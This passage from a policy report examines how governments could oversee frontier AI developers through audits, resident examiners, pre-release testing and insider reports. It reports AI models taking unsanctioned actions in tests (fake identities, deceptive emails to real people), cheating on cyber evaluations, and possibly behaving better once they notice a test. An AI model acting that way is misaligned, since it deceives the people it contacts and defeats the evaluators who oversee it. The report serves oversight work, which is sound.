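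At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time with limited access to private information. The best outside evaluations, including METR's, have roughly done this. At higher levels, auditors get more private information and more access to the organisation, and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they verify continuously and use methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. AVERI thinks this would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

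The institute recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It considers the top of the scale a research problem, since nobody yet knows how to provide that much assurance at a reasonable cost.

The scale helps an official decide how much weight to give a clean report. Ranbaxy's false stability tests would probably have passed a level 1 audit, because the paperwork was in order. The official should also ask which level the company could have had, because choosing level 1 when it could afford level 2 is weak evidence that it preferred not to be examined closely.

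### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None is law, and Trump opposes federal legislation. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ considerably in what the regulator would see.

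| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| When | Continuously, with a report at least every six months (July text) | Before release | Before internal or external deployment |
| What officials get | Verifiers' reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk (July text) | Verified evidence for a licence | Their own test results |

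Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat who supported it, has since revised it without him. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the most detailed on auditors' access. It would require the largest developers to give a licensed verifier unredacted records and access to systems and staff. The verifier would assess risks from both internal use and release, and would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first.

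If a developer withheld something important, the verifier would have to describe the gap in its report. This rule is valuable because officials would learn that something had been withheld. Under the accord, they can't tell whether an auditor saw everything or almost nothing.

The July text also has serious gaps. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. The main duties also depend on revenue. A developer must report on internal risk only if it has taken in more than $50 million over three years, and it needs a licensed verifier only if it has taken in more than $5 billion. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, would probably escape both duties, although officials know least about companies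 of this kind.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could then withhold approval, which is the FDA's strongest means of getting answers. But that power would give officials little leverage over a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. Its staff could keep using the model without applying for approval.

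### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would address that problem by requiring tests before a company deploys a model, even internally. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline in November and draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is the only Republican supporter so far. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that "no industry gets to police itself" and states that the Act would include civil penalties.

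An evaluator who works inside the company has several advantages over one who tests its models from outside. She can use the "helpful-only" version and the same tools as the staff, so her tests measure the model's real ability more closely. If her result is much worse than the developer's own, she can ask staff in person why. She can also see which models staff are excited about, which a formal list may not show until weeks later.

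An examiner's hardest problem would be deciding what to test, because developers train many versions of a model rather than one finished model at a time. Suppose a company makes 50 versions a year that its staff could use for real work, and a thorough test takes one team two weeks. The team could test only 26 of them. It would need a rule for choosing, such as testing any version that beats the last one tested by a fixed margin on the company's own benchmarks, plus a few others at random. Without the random checks, a company that knew the margin could avoid a test by stopping its measurements just below it.

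The phrase "internal deployment" would also need a careful definition. If it meant use by the whole company, a developer could give a model to 200 researchers for months and say that it had not yet deployed the model. If it meant any use, researchers could not try a new version without waiting for an official. A definition based on the number of users or the kind of work the model does would be more practical.

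CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would have other powers that depend on having people inside AI companies. It could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the inputs it uses to develop them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a limit, an official would need to see how the company assigns its chips and how much of the research its models do without a person checking, so quarterly summaries would not be enough.

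The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it may make staff less willing to write down worrying results that a court could later read. An AI law that combines liability with examination should therefore include a protection like the one banks have when they show examiners their lawyers' advice.

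The draft's biggest weakness is delay. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At the recent pace, the best public models would gain about 21 points on Epoch AI's index in that time, which is most of the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but no evaluators would be inside the companies to tell the Secretary when one was needed. Placing a few observers at each company in the first months would help more than perfecting the standards first.

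### Auditors whom the company pays

The usual objection to private auditors is that wanting the company to hire them again can bias their reports. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a field experiment from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were above it.

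The researchers chose a random group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, they could not tell how much of the effect came from payment alone.

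The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar companies from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, and would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved too dangerous. These rules would help, but the company would still choose its verifier. A regulator could instead collect the fees and assign the auditors, as in Gujarat. Repeating an auditor's measurements would be harder for AI, since two competent teams can get different results from the same model, but officials could at least check whether an auditor had read the transcripts it claimed to have read.

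Government evaluators avoid the conflict over fees. They may still hope for a job at the company, where pay is far higher.

### Expertise, security and capture

An examiner does not need to understand a frontier model's inner workings to notice that a planned test never took place, or that staff have been using the model for six weeks without an assessment. Examiners who visit several companies also learn how each one assesses its models, which no employee of a single company knows. Judging the models themselves is harder, because few people can do it and most of them work for the companies. Trump was right about the inner workings when he said, after signing the accord, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

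The number of staff needed is manageable. Teams of 20 at six companies would total 120 people, less than twice the 65 examiners one US agency once had at JPMorgan Chase alone. Paying them enough is harder, and the regulator would need an exemption from ordinary government pay scales.

Companies also worry that more visitors mean more chances for someone to steal a model's weights. Twenty vetted officials add little risk at a company where hundreds of staff already have access, and examiners rarely need a copy of the weights. They can run the model on the company's machines and read documents in a locked room. The July FRONTIER text would also let companies restrict note-taking and copying during compliance audits. But a company could use these restrictions to slow an inconvenient investigation, so the regulator should be able to overrule them.

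Capture is the most serious objection to resident examiners. People who share an office with a company's staff come to see things as the staff do, and Silicon Valley Bank showed that examiners can find problems and still fail to act. One remedy is to rotate examiners. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited its resident inspectors to seven years at a nuclear plant. Two years might be a better limit in AI, where staff and methods change quickly. Another remedy is to have a separate team, based away from the company, repeat a sample of the examiners' work.

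Scholars have proposed supervising AI developers much as governments supervise banks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, suggests giving supervisory authorities enforcement powers. Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) considers supervision at length and defines it as direct powers to gather information, combined with wide discretion over how to use them. Such supervision suits AI because a detailed rule written today may be useless in a year.

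Discretion also makes capture harmful, because an examiner who may choose whether to act can always wait. AI examiners would lack the accounting rules and long record of failures that bank examiners can learn from. A sensible compromise is to let examiners decide what to investigate but set some consequences in advance. For example, a company that had used an untested model for a month would have to suspend that use until the test was complete, whatever the examiner thought of its reasons.

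Examiners also need staff to feel free to answer their questions. It is less certain that staff will feel free to do so since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, in a dispute partly about communication with METR. Officials with a legal right to question employees would be in a stronger position than METR, as long as the law also protected the employees who answered.

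## Government testing of unreleased models

An examiner can learn what a company knows about its model, but the company may not know everything the model can do. To find out more, officials have to test the model themselves, much as bank supervisors run their own stress tests.

### How a test runs

A test begins with an agreement that gives a public body access to a model for a limited time and specifies who may see the results. The testers then have to establish which version of the model they are getting. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains that the institute wants both a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, to measure what the model can do, and the version meant for customers, to test the safeguards. The institute also wants to be able to switch safeguards off and train the model further, since a determined attacker might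 manage both.

Turning safeguards off makes a test more dangerous. In July 2026, UK AISI ran cyber tests with internet access on and important safeguards off, and the models took 19 unsanctioned actions over 122 runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails to real people. The institute found no resulting harm and has since tightened its security.

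UK AISI designs its tasks and scoring rules and drafts a report before it receives the model. This makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, just as registration does for a drug trial. The institute leaves the final prompts open because testers have to adapt them to the model.

Many cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises. The testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, on a practice computer, and the model has to break in and find it. Software can score the result. Answers about biology are harder to score, so experts list what a good answer should contain and another AI model marks the answers. The institute first compares that model's marks with those of human experts. In an uplift study, some people get an AI model and others get only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and the testers compare how well the two groups do. Uplift studies come closest to measuring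 the danger, but they take too long to cover every subject. CAISI has published draft guidance on them and will take comments until February 2027, according to its parent agency, the US standards body NIST.

Before scoring the model, the testers work on elicitation, which includes looking for ways round its refusals. They practise on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because tuning the setup to the test questions would make the model look more capable than it is.

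The institute's main reported statistic is pass@k, which AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The choice of k greatly affects the score. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, its expected score is 10% with one attempt and 65% with ten (1 − 0.9^10).

Someone also has to read the transcripts to check for cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag through a mistake in the test setup may have shown real skill, but not necessarily the skill the testers wanted to measure.

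All this takes time. The institute's 2024 account describes three levels of testing:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report.
- If the results are worrying, testers add manual elicitation and some attacks by experts, which take one to two weeks.
- Full expert teams, and perhaps an uplift study, can take several weeks.

A model that needed all three, one after another, would probably take more than a month.

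### What each kind of access allows

Most testers use an interface to send requests to a model on the company's computers. With a copy of the weights, they could run the model on their own computers. Access to the company's internal records is a third option, which testers can combine with either of the others.

| Access | What testers can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send prompts, connect tools and repeat attempts | Refusals may hide what the model can do |
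| Interface with safeguards off and extra training allowed | Measure ability more directly | The company still controls the version and may see the questions |
| Copy of the weights | Retrain the model, study its internal workings and keep the questions secret | Testers need many chips, and a thief has another place to steal from |
| Internal records | Compare results with the company's and learn which other versions exist | The records cover only what the company tried |

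Testers who use an interface can't easily tell whether they have the same model as the company's staff. They can partly check by repeating some of the company's own tests. If their scores are much lower than the company's, they may have the wrong version or may have set it up badly.

Government testers also have to keep their test questions secret. A company that kept a record of the questions could train its next model on the answers, perhaps by accident, and the test would be worthless. UK AISI therefore wants companies to promise not to log its requests. The problem is worse for an intelligence agency, whose questions might reveal which software flaws it knows about.

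Weights are the most complete form of access, but testers who want to measure capability should not ask for them first. The company's engineers know best how to get good work out of their model, so testers with a good interface, the internal results and regular conversations with those engineers may learn more than testers with only the weights.

### What repeated failure proves

Suppose a model fails a hacking task in 20 independent attempts. If its true chance of success is p, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. The test therefore rules out success rates above 14% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 14%, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed about 95% of the time.

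| Failures, with no success | Highest rate still plausible | Chance that an attacker with 20 tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,170 | 0.26% | 5% |

To be confident that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker. Recording how far the model got in each attempt helps, because a model that keeps failing at the last step is more worrying than one that fails at the first.

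The calculation also assumes that no single problem spoils every attempt. If a tool is broken, 300 failures are no more informative than one. The same is true if every attempt stops too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and reports that no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded only failures on this attack.

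The institute found that the length of cyber task that leading models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. It recommends testing at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest one, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. (More computation doesn't always help: on a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.)

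Testing models with large token budgets is expensive. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, 300 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost $150,000. A government could afford that for one important task, but 100 such tasks would cost $15 million.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in one set of tests because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of a model's capabilities than a high one.

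### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, on individual hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

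The longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did three times, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The model's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the institute expected it to do better with more.

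Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. The institute cautioned that this showed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network.

The successes were also limited, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding helps officials identify who is most at risk.

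About a month later, the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones, together with the first solution of Cooling Tower, probably reflects a real improvement. The rise alone could be luck, because if both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six about 18% of the time. An official relying on the April result would have underestimated the May version, which had the same name.

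### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro without an agreement because the Chinese developer had published the weights. In April 2026, it ran the model on chips it had rented. It first repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check that it had set the model up correctly, then ran nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

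CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did badly.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
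| PortBench (unpublished software tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private reasoning puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, but was 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests whose questions developers could not easily have seen. DeepSeek may have trained for the public tests, deliberately or not. But all three models score at least 90% on GPQA-Diamond, so that test could not have separated them by much in any case.

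CAISI combined the results into one scale, on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

The eight-month figure depends on which tests and token limits are used. CAISI allowed about a million tokens, weighted by type, for each hacking task, and estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the tasks. UK AISI later compared leading open models, including DeepSeek's, with closed models on cyber tasks alone, and estimated that the open models were four to seven months behind.

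CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is a good example of how to check a developer's claims. It also shows the limits of testing a foreign developer's models, since CAISI learned nothing about any stronger model that DeepSeek had not released.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

American companies gave the government access to their models by agreement well before the 2026 executive order. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes agreements for the institute to get access to major new models before and after release, do joint research with the companies, and work with its British counterpart to give them feedback on possible safety improvements.

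Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements with CAISI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that companies had not yet released. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings, where a company need not see the questions.

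These arrangements are valuable and have probably given American officials a better view of frontier models than any filing would. But the companies choose which models to submit, so CAISI may not have seen everything important, even after forty evaluations.

The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Intelligence officials lead the classified work on hacking. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* reported that some in the administration thought this duplicated CAISI's existing work. It also reported doubts about whether CAISI could keep publishing its results.

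### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

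The order also tells agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose those partners

Officials must protect the company's secrets and guard against theft by insiders. The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

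A classified benchmark, like a secret stress test, has the advantage that developers can't train for it. But developers also don't know where the threshold is, although officials may share their assessments. A larger limitation is that the threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not meet it.

Thirty days should be enough for automated tests and some expert work, but perhaps not for the most thorough tests that UK AISI describes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a review could miss risks if it is short, if its criteria are narrow, or if a major developer refuses to take part. It also notes that gathering sensitive model details in government systems creates a target for attackers.

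It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need approval for their lists of partners, though a White House official said that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases. A company that had seen the Commerce Department restrict Anthropic's models would hesitate to refuse a request.

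### The August framework

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with developers on 4 August.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would review the models, keep them in high-security environments, and keep detailed records of who used them.

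Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes technical sense because a model can change a lot in its last weeks of development, as the two tests of Mythos Preview suggest, and officials don't want to spend a month testing a version that nobody will use. But a company's staff may already have been using the model for weeks when the review starts.

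A reported restriction on employee access might reduce this problem. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that the company's own employees would have to restrict their use of the model while officials tested it. The sentence could also refer to government employees, since it comes just before the rules on security and records. Even on Nolan's reading, the restriction would apply only during the review and would not affect earlier use.

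### Undisclosed models

The America First Policy Institute objects that the order's testing arrangement covers only models that a company plans to release to others. A developer could build a model with dangerous hacking abilities and use it internally for months without the 30 days ever beginning. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is the kind of model that could fall outside the arrangement.

The order does let developers ask about models "under development", but the institute points out that it is unclear whether this involves any government testing, or at what stage. The institute proposes three possible remedies:

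1. The agencies could interpret the voluntary framework to cover undisclosed models. A company would offer access as soon as a model matched or beat its best existing model on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development.
2. The president could require leading companies to give agencies access at that same point.
3. Companies could report regularly, perhaps every month, on their best undisclosed models. The reports could include test scores, security weaknesses and how much computing power the models use. The president could make them compulsory or voluntary.

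The first remedy is the easiest because it only requires reinterpreting the order, but a company could still decline. The second would do the most to close the gap, though the president would need a legal basis for it outside the order. The third would tell officials that a model exists and what the company thinks it can do, but they could not check this. That would still be much better than knowing nothing, and officials could use the reports to decide which models to ask for.

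A company can't know whether its model meets the proposed trigger until someone runs the classified benchmark, so it would have to invite officials to test every promising version or guess from its own results. A published set of tests could be used first to decide which versions should go to the officials for the classified test.

### Britain's access

UK AISI has no legal right to test models before release, so it depends on developers to give it access. On 9 September 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing for the first time. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic.

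The American order is a likely explanation. It in effect requests that companies let the US government test a model first, during a 30-day period before they release it to other trusted partners. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. If the British institute has to wait for the Americans to finish, a company in a hurry to release its model may leave no time for a second test.

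The United States would also be worse off without British tests. UK AISI has published some of the most detailed evaluations of hacking ability, and two teams working separately are more likely to find a capability than one team alone. If each team had an independent 60% chance of finding it, there would be an 84% chance that at least one did.

Britain could pass a law requiring tests before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out legislation, eWeek reports. Such a law would do little about a model that a Californian company used only in the United States.

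### The EU's power to evaluate

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge whether the provider is complying when the documents it has obtained are not enough. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a company that refuses.

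*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It is doubtful that they cover a model the company has never offered there, because the Act exempts research and testing before release.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers began. If a thorough evaluation took six people six weeks, the unit could do about 50 a year, provided its staff had no other work. The number of staff may therefore matter less than having enough specialists in hacking and biology and enough money for computing.

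Companies may also be less helpful to an office that can fine them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI labs as reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. It also says that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. A company could comply by offering an ordinary interface and leaving the testers to work out the best prompts and tools. The AI Office should specify what it needs in each request: a helpful-only version of the model, permission to train it further, the company's own results, and time with the engineers who produced them.

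## What insiders can tell a government

People who work with an undisclosed model know that it exists, how hard the company has tried to draw out its capabilities, and what managers plan to do with it. An official who tests only the models a company submits may learn none of this. Western governments faced a similar problem with secret Soviet weapons. Insiders helped them a great deal in two cases, though officials were slow to use the information from the first insider.

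### Penkovsky and the missile estimates

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) describes a CIA report of 16 May in which he correctly called the missile gap a hoax, since the Soviet ICBM programme hardly existed. He also warned, again correctly, that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because so much of its economy was working towards them.

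Three weeks later, the US intelligence agencies agreed their June 1961 estimate, giving Penkovsky's report almost no weight. John Maury, who ran the CIA's Soviet operations, asked two colleagues why and recorded their answers in a memo, *Conversations with Messrs. Ed Proctor and Jack Smith* (1961). Proctor told him that the estimate mentioned the report only in a footnote and that nobody at the meeting had raised it. The agencies probably trusted Penkovsky, but he had heard the information from someone they knew nothing about. They would have had to grade that person "F", meaning they could not judge his reliability, and they would not change a national estimate on the word of an F source. Smith added that the report "did not exactly fit the views of anyone at the meeting".

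Proctor's reason was fair, since a second-hand claim from an unknown person is weak evidence, but Smith's was a poor reason to ignore the report. The agencies could have included the claim with a low probability and asked Penkovsky how his contact knew. Satellite photographs resolved the question that summer.

By January 1962 the CIA was taking his reports much more seriously. A new one in the same series described a Soviet push to strengthen the missile force, and Helms, in *Memorandum from Helms to McCone, January 25*, vouched for the source as a senior Soviet official who had been reliable before. Two weeks later the CIA's director told President Kennedy that this report and other fragments suggested the missile estimates might be too low, according to *Memorandum from Earman to Deputy Director for Intelligence* (Earman, 1962). The existing forecast for mid-1963 was about right. *Memorandum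 for the Record Prepared by Maury, January 26* (Maury, 1962) shows that analysts had already concluded the Soviet Union could not finish such a programme by Khrushchev's alleged deadline, the end of 1962. An insider may know what leaders have ordered without knowing whether the factories can produce it.

Penkovsky's documents were probably more useful than his conversation, because analysts could compare them with each other and with photographs, which they could not do with a remark he had overheard. He supplied about 5,000 pages in Russian, including a top-secret journal of the missile forces that explained how their units worked. The Soviet authorities arrested him in October 1962 and executed him the following year.

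### The hidden germ-weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed them. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 people at its height. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site.

When Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, he supplied details about weapons, of which British analysts had little knowledge. Christopher Davis, a British defence intelligence analyst at the time, recalled in an interview, Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, that analysts already knew "quite a lot of the bones". An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 had made them suspicious, but academics were sceptical.

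Davis was most alarmed to learn from Pasechnik that part of the programme was strategic, meaning that it prepared diseases such as plague and smallpox for use against large civilian populations. This purpose would have been very hard to detect by satellite, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons.

Pasechnik also described work on anthrax, Ebola and Q fever, according to Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*. Several later events tested or confirmed his account:

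- In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors confronted the Soviet government in private. It denied everything. Soviet papers that Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* have since confirmed that senior officials knew of the concealment and chose to continue it.
- In January 1991 a joint team visited four sites over two weeks. Its hosts had cleaned up, but at one site the team found a steel test chamber with heavy dents in the door. The hosts blamed workmen who had used a hammer to make the door fit.
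- In 1992 Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, defected to the United States and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had described.
- In April 1992 President Yeltsin issued a decree confirming that the programme had been offensive, and Russia later made a declaration to the United Nations, as The Spectator (1993) reported.

Davis noted that Biopreparat's civilian status also let it use commercial secrecy as an excuse to keep inspectors out of rooms. The inspectors did better than uninformed visitors would have because they arrived knowing what to look for.

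Even these insiders had a limited view. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, and picked up some of what they knew from military scientists in relaxed moments. Alibek describes stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax in *Biohazard*. But Western experts had still not visited the military's own laboratories when Davis wrote in 1999, so they could not check everything Alibek and Pasechnik had told them.

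### How to check an insider's claim

In a third case, an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, and whom American intelligence called Curveball, made up a story about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The US government used it in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. A presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all of the American intelligence on these laboratories had come from him. American intelligence officers had not been able to question him properly before the war. Satellite photographs showed a wall across a route that he said the laboratories used, but analysts explained it away.

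Analysts ignored Penkovsky's true report and accepted Curveball's false one partly because of how well each fitted their existing views. Officials who receive a tip about an AI company should therefore write down, before they investigate, what they would expect to find if it were true and if it were false.

A second source helps only if it is independent. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a dangerous model. An employee then reports that it is, and the officials judge that she would be ten times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. Her report raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, or a probability of about 53%. A second, equally credible employee would raise the probability to 92% if he had independent knowledge, but would leave it at 53% if he had only heard the story from her.

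Checking a tip about a domestic AI company should be much easier than checking Pasechnik's, if officials have the legal power to demand records. A tip is most useful when the insider gives details that identify a record to request, such as the date of a test or the internal name of a model. Officials then don't have to take the employee's word for what the test found.

### What keeps AI staff silent

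AI companies require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, usually for good reasons. These agreements can't lawfully stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, but staff may not know that, and much of what worries them isn't a crime. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals no secrets.

Pay and visas add to the pressure not to report. A large part of a researcher's pay is often shares in the company. A foreign employee on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, normally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The field is also small, so someone who reports one company may worry that the others won't hire them.

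These pressures became public at OpenAI in 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity (equity he had already earned) by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. After the press reported the terms that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and it released most former staff from the non-disparagement terms.

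In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. For example, an employee might discover that a model can help design a pathogen and that her company has tested it for only two days. If no law requires a longer test, she has no violation to report.

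Some staff resign and speak out. One such resignation, by an Anthropic researcher, largely prompted negotiations over a Senate AI safety bill, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But former employees are usually still bound by confidentiality, so legislators may hear that someone is alarmed without seeing the evidence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

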